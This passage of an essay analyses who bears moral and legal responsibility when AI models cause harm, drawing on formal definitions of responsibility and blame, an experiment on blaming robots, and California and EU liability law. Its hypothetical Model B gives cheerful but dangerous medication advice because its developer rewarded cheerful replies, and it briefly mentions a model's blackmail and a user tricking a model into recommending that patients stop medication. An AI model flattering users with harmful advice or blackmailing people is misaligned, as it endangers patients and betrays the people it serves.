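Users also vary in how much responsibility they bear. If a patient asks an honest question, believes the answer and has a seizure as a result, he has contributed to it, but it would be cruel to hold him accountable, especially if the developer advertised the model for medical questions. Someone who tricks a model into recommending that people stop their medication, and then posts the result as advice from a doctor, bears a great deal of responsibility. The clinic is also a user, and it already had a duty to its patients long before it adopted a chatbot.

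The model contributed to the harm more directly than anyone. It can be answerable only if it has obligations and can give its own reasons, and philosophers disagree about whether any existing model meets those conditions. A model will readily produce an apology when asked, but the apology tells the man something useful only if it reports what actually led to the answer.

One objection to Kiener is that people who worry about responsibility gaps are worried about blame, and answerability doesn't give them anyone to blame. Kiener replies that a gap exists only where responsibility is needed as well as absent. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, and we don't call that a gap. If victims get explanations and reassurance, and developers have an incentive to be careful, it isn't clear what blame would add when no one has done anything wrong. If the answers reveal that someone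 was careless, we can blame that person.

This argument is persuasive when the developer was careful, but less so when somebody was at fault and nobody can find out who, for example because the company kept no record of who approved a bad reward. That is a real gap in responsibility, although better records would do more to close it than a new theory of responsibility. Explaining how a harm happened also doesn't cover the injured person's medical bills.

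### Degrees of responsibility

A measure of each contributor's responsibility would be useful. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) define a person's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the minimum number of other things that would have had to change for that person's contribution to be decisive.

Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, each of the 6 is decisive, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, 5 other people would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. With a vote of 1,001 to 0, the degree is 1/501.

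Training documents can be like votes in a landslide. Suppose the patients' forum contains 1,000 posts that recommend stopping medication, and any 100 of them would have been enough to push Model A's rate of harmful answers above the permitted 1%. (Real training has no such sharp threshold, but the definition needs an outcome that either happens or doesn't.) Someone would have to remove 900 of the other posts to make a particular post decisive, so each post's degree of responsibility is 1/901. If the forum had contained only 100 such posts, each one's degree would be 1.

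These degrees of responsibility aren't shares of a whole, because they don't add up to a fixed total. The degrees for the 1,000 posts add up to about 1.1, and those for the 100 posts add up to 100. In the two elections, the degrees for the winner's supporters add up to about 1.8 and 6. Shapley values would add up to the whole effect, but Chockler and Halpern are measuring something else.

Degrees of responsibility also don't reflect the size of a contribution. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes one voter who controls a single vote and another who controls 1,000. If the second voter is allowed to split those votes, the first can still have a degree of 1/2, because only one other thing, how the second voter votes, has to change before the first voter's vote is decisive.

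By the same reasoning, the developer has a degree of responsibility of 1, even if each person who wrote the posts has a degree of only 1/901, because leaving out the forum alone would have kept the rate below 1%. A moderator who could have deleted all the posts at once would also have a degree of 1. On this definition, a developer therefore can't reduce its own responsibility by pointing out how many people wrote the bad advice. It could lower its degree for including the forum to 1/2 by showing that a second dataset would have taught the model the same thing, but that is hardly a defence if the developer chose both.

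Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which depends on what someone believed before acting. Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, knowing that one rifle has a live bullet and the others have blanks. The man with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the rest have 0. If each man thought the bullet was equally likely to be in any of the rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. This matches the Control Principle, since none of them controlled who got the bullet.

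Even this differs from blame in the ordinary sense. Chockler and Halpern say their definitions deliberately ignore people's intentions and what else they could have done, both of which matter morally. A medical leaflet that quotes a myth to refute it could therefore have the same degree as a post that recommends the myth.

### Comparing a developer with its alternatives

A later definition takes the alternatives into account. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare what someone did with each other option they had. For each option, they calculate

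(reduction in the chance of harm) × (*N* − extra cost) / *N*

and the highest result is the degree of blameworthiness. The extra cost is how much more the other option would have cost the person, or zero if it was cheaper. *N* can be any number above the highest cost, and a larger *N* makes cost less of an excuse. They include cost because we don't usually blame Bob for Tom's death if he could have saved Tom only by dying himself.

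Suppose a developer has three options:

| Option | Chance that a user has a serious seizure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Release the model now | 30% | Nothing |
| Pay neurologists to correct the data, then release it | 10% | $2 million |
| Never release it | 0% | $50 million in lost profit |

Let *N* be $60 million. If the developer releases the model now, the comparison with correcting the data gives 0.2 × 58/60, or about 0.19. The comparison with never releasing it gives 0.05, because that option costs so much. The degree is the larger of the two, 0.19. If the developer corrects the data first, the only safer option is not to release the model, and the degree falls to 0.02. With *N* at $600 million, the degree is 0.275 for releasing now and 0.09 for correcting the data first.

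So a developer that takes every reasonable care still has a small degree of blameworthiness, and its size depends on how seriously we take the option of not releasing the model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the weight given to cost is somewhat subjective. The formula is useful mainly for finding where people who disagree about a developer are likely to differ.

The formula is also a kind of relative assessment, but its baseline is better than the training data for judging a developer. Model A's developer gets no credit under the formula for a model that gives harmful answers at a fifth of the rate in its data. Bad data matter only if they made the safer options more expensive or less effective.

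The probabilities are the ones the developer believed when it acted. A developer that ran no tests might sincerely have believed that the risk was zero, and its degree of blame would then be zero. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same difficulty with a doctor who has never heard of a drug's well-known side effects. They point out that a lawyer would argue that the court should use what the doctor ought to have known. We should also judge developers by what they ought to have known, because otherwise they will have a reason not to test.

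### Conditions that an AI system might meet

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, proposes a definition that could apply to the AI system itself. An agent is responsible for an outcome if it had control over its action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed it could have avoided being responsible by doing something else. The last condition holds in either of two situations:

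- Another action would have made the outcome less likely.
- Another action would have left the outcome just as likely, but made it less likely that the agent would be the one to cause it.

The second possibility matters when each of two developers is certain that the other will offer the same patients an equally bad chatbot. Neither makes a seizure more likely by releasing its own, so under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula neither is at all blameworthy for one. Beckers raises this problem with two assassins who each expect the other to shoot, and finds it unacceptable that nobody should be responsible. On Beckers's definition, a developer whose chatbot causes a seizure can't avoid responsibility by saying that a competitor's would have caused it anyway.

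Beckers assumes that an AI system has control whenever its program runs correctly. A model's training is therefore no excuse, because a badly trained model still runs correctly. Hakli and Mäkelä would object that the model's values aren't its own. But Beckers is defining a kind of responsibility that is weaker than blameworthiness: it is necessary but not sufficient for deserving blame or praise.

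The condition about beliefs would separate the two medical models if Model A is mistaken about the danger while Model B estimates it correctly but favours cheerful answers. Only Model B estimates that a different answer would make a seizure less likely, so only Model B could be responsible. But applying the test requires deciding what counts as a model's estimate. The model calculates probabilities for tokens, not seizures, and if we ask it how dangerous stopping is, the number it gives may depend on how we phrase the question.

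A verdict against Model B would not reduce its developer's responsibility. The developer rewarded cheerful replies and released the model, and those choices have the same consequences whether or not we also hold the model responsible.

### Whom people actually blame

People may blame a machine whatever philosophers conclude. In an online experiment, Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, told 513 Americans about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Each participant read one of 12 versions of the story and rated Jarvis on seven-point scales. Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence that could make its own decisions. The versions also varied whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and whether the season was dry, in which case many people became seriously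 ill, or rainy, in which case nobody did.

The agent's knowledge had the largest effect on blame, with a partial eta squared (a standard measure of effect size) of 0.219, compared with 0.038 for the kind of agent. Participants thought the action about equally wrong regardless of which agent did it. They also attributed knowledge to the robot as readily as to the human, even when they could choose a more cautious description, such as that it "had information".

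Surprisingly, the robot got less blame than the human or the company when people became ill. When the robot knew about the pollution, it also got less blame if people became ill than if nobody did, whereas a bad outcome usually increases blame. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when people have suffered, we look for a human who is really responsible. If they are right, people intuitively try to close responsibility gaps.

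The experiment doesn't test this explanation, because participants rated only Jarvis, not the farming company or the people who built the robot. The difference between the two outcomes was also barely significant (*p* = 0.047), and an average of about 43 people read each version. Stuart and Kneer add that their results don't fit earlier work by Bertram Malle and colleagues, who found that people sometimes blame robots more than humans for harmful decisions.

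The story doesn't explain how the robot learned to farm. To test whether people blame a robot less for what it learned in training, researchers could tell some participants that it had learned from farmers who used the fertiliser carelessly, and others that it had learned from careful ones. They could then ask how much blame the robot, its maker and those farmers deserve. Participants told about the careless farmers might well blame the robot just as much as the others do, and be angrier with its maker.

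Some evidence suggests that people judge an action partly by what they expected of the agent. Beckers describes research by Lara Kirfel and David Lagnado in which an outcome depended on two agents. People held the agent who acted out of character more responsible when both had to act for the outcome to happen, but held the agent who acted typically more responsible when either action was enough. Both judgments are relative assessments, but the baseline is the agent's own habits. Models A and B have the same habit of giving the harmful answer 2% of the time, so we can't infer from these results whether people would care that only one of them learned it from its data.

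### What a defendant can argue in California

Courts have to rule on responsibility even though philosophers still disagree about it. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

No defendant had yet won with that argument, according to *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill. But Air Canada had tried a similar one. In 2022 its chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to travel to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal disagreed and awarded Moffatt $812.02. Air Canada was the company using the chatbot, and the California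 rule also covers companies that use AI systems, so it applies to the clinic as well as Model A's developer.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that an early version of the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system worked. The final law expressly allows evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of other people or companies.

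A developer can therefore still cite its training data in its defense. When Anthropic attributed its model's blackmail to internet text, it wasn't claiming that the model had acted autonomously. Model A's developer could argue that the forum's operator was partly at fault for leaving up dangerous posts, or that a supplier had lied about checking the data. It could also retrain the model without the forum to show that the posts made no difference. But if it argues only that the model learned bad behavior nobody intended, it comes close to the argument that the law forbids. It would do better to explain why it couldn't have foreseen the behavior.

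If the woman with epilepsy sues for negligence, the law still requires her to show that the defendant failed to take ordinary care and that this failure injured her. The court can also consider whether she was careless herself. A developer that took every reasonable care could well defeat her claim, and she would then have to bear the cost of the seizure.

### Liability without fault in the European Union

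Product liability can shift that cost to a company that did nothing wrong. The European Union has had such rules since 1985 and, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, updated them in 2024. The new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. If the developer released Model A earlier, the old rules still apply.

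According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a business that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people even if it is not at fault, but this no-fault liability will not cover money the agent loses. JPMorgan, for example, leaves its clients to bear any losses its agent causes.

An injured person has to show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This standard is absolute, so a patient is entitled to expect the same safety from a medical chatbot whether it learned medicine from textbooks or from a forum. Model A's improvement on its data therefore wouldn't help its developer. The developer might argue instead that advice is information, which the Directive doesn't treat as a product, and courts will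 have to decide whether that argument protects a chatbot's developer.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. Member states may restrict this defence. The test is objective, so a developer can't rely on its own engineers' ignorance of the problem. The defence would fail for Model A, because a tester who asked 200 realistic questions about stopping epilepsy medication would have a 98% chance of seeing the harmful answer at least once. A developer would have a better case if its model failed in a way that no existing method could have revealed. The careful developer's case falls between these two, because its testers missed a phrasing that they could in principle have tried.

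The Directive also lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets, once an injured person has made a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. For an AI model, the evidence could include test results and perhaps records of the training data. A patient might therefore learn more about Model A in court than an auditor could from the public summary of its training data.

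Some harms fall outside these rules. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps left when the EU withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive, including who is responsible when an AI agent causes harm during testing. The Product Liability Directive may not help there, because the developer hasn't yet put the agent on the market. The European Parliament is divided over whether to bring back liability rules for AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). A Green member argued that if a phone charger explodes in your house, "we never call it innovative". Product liability already covers the charger and will cover many injuries from AI products, but it won't cover a customer whose AI agent loses his savings. He will have to rely on his contract or prove that somebody was at fault.
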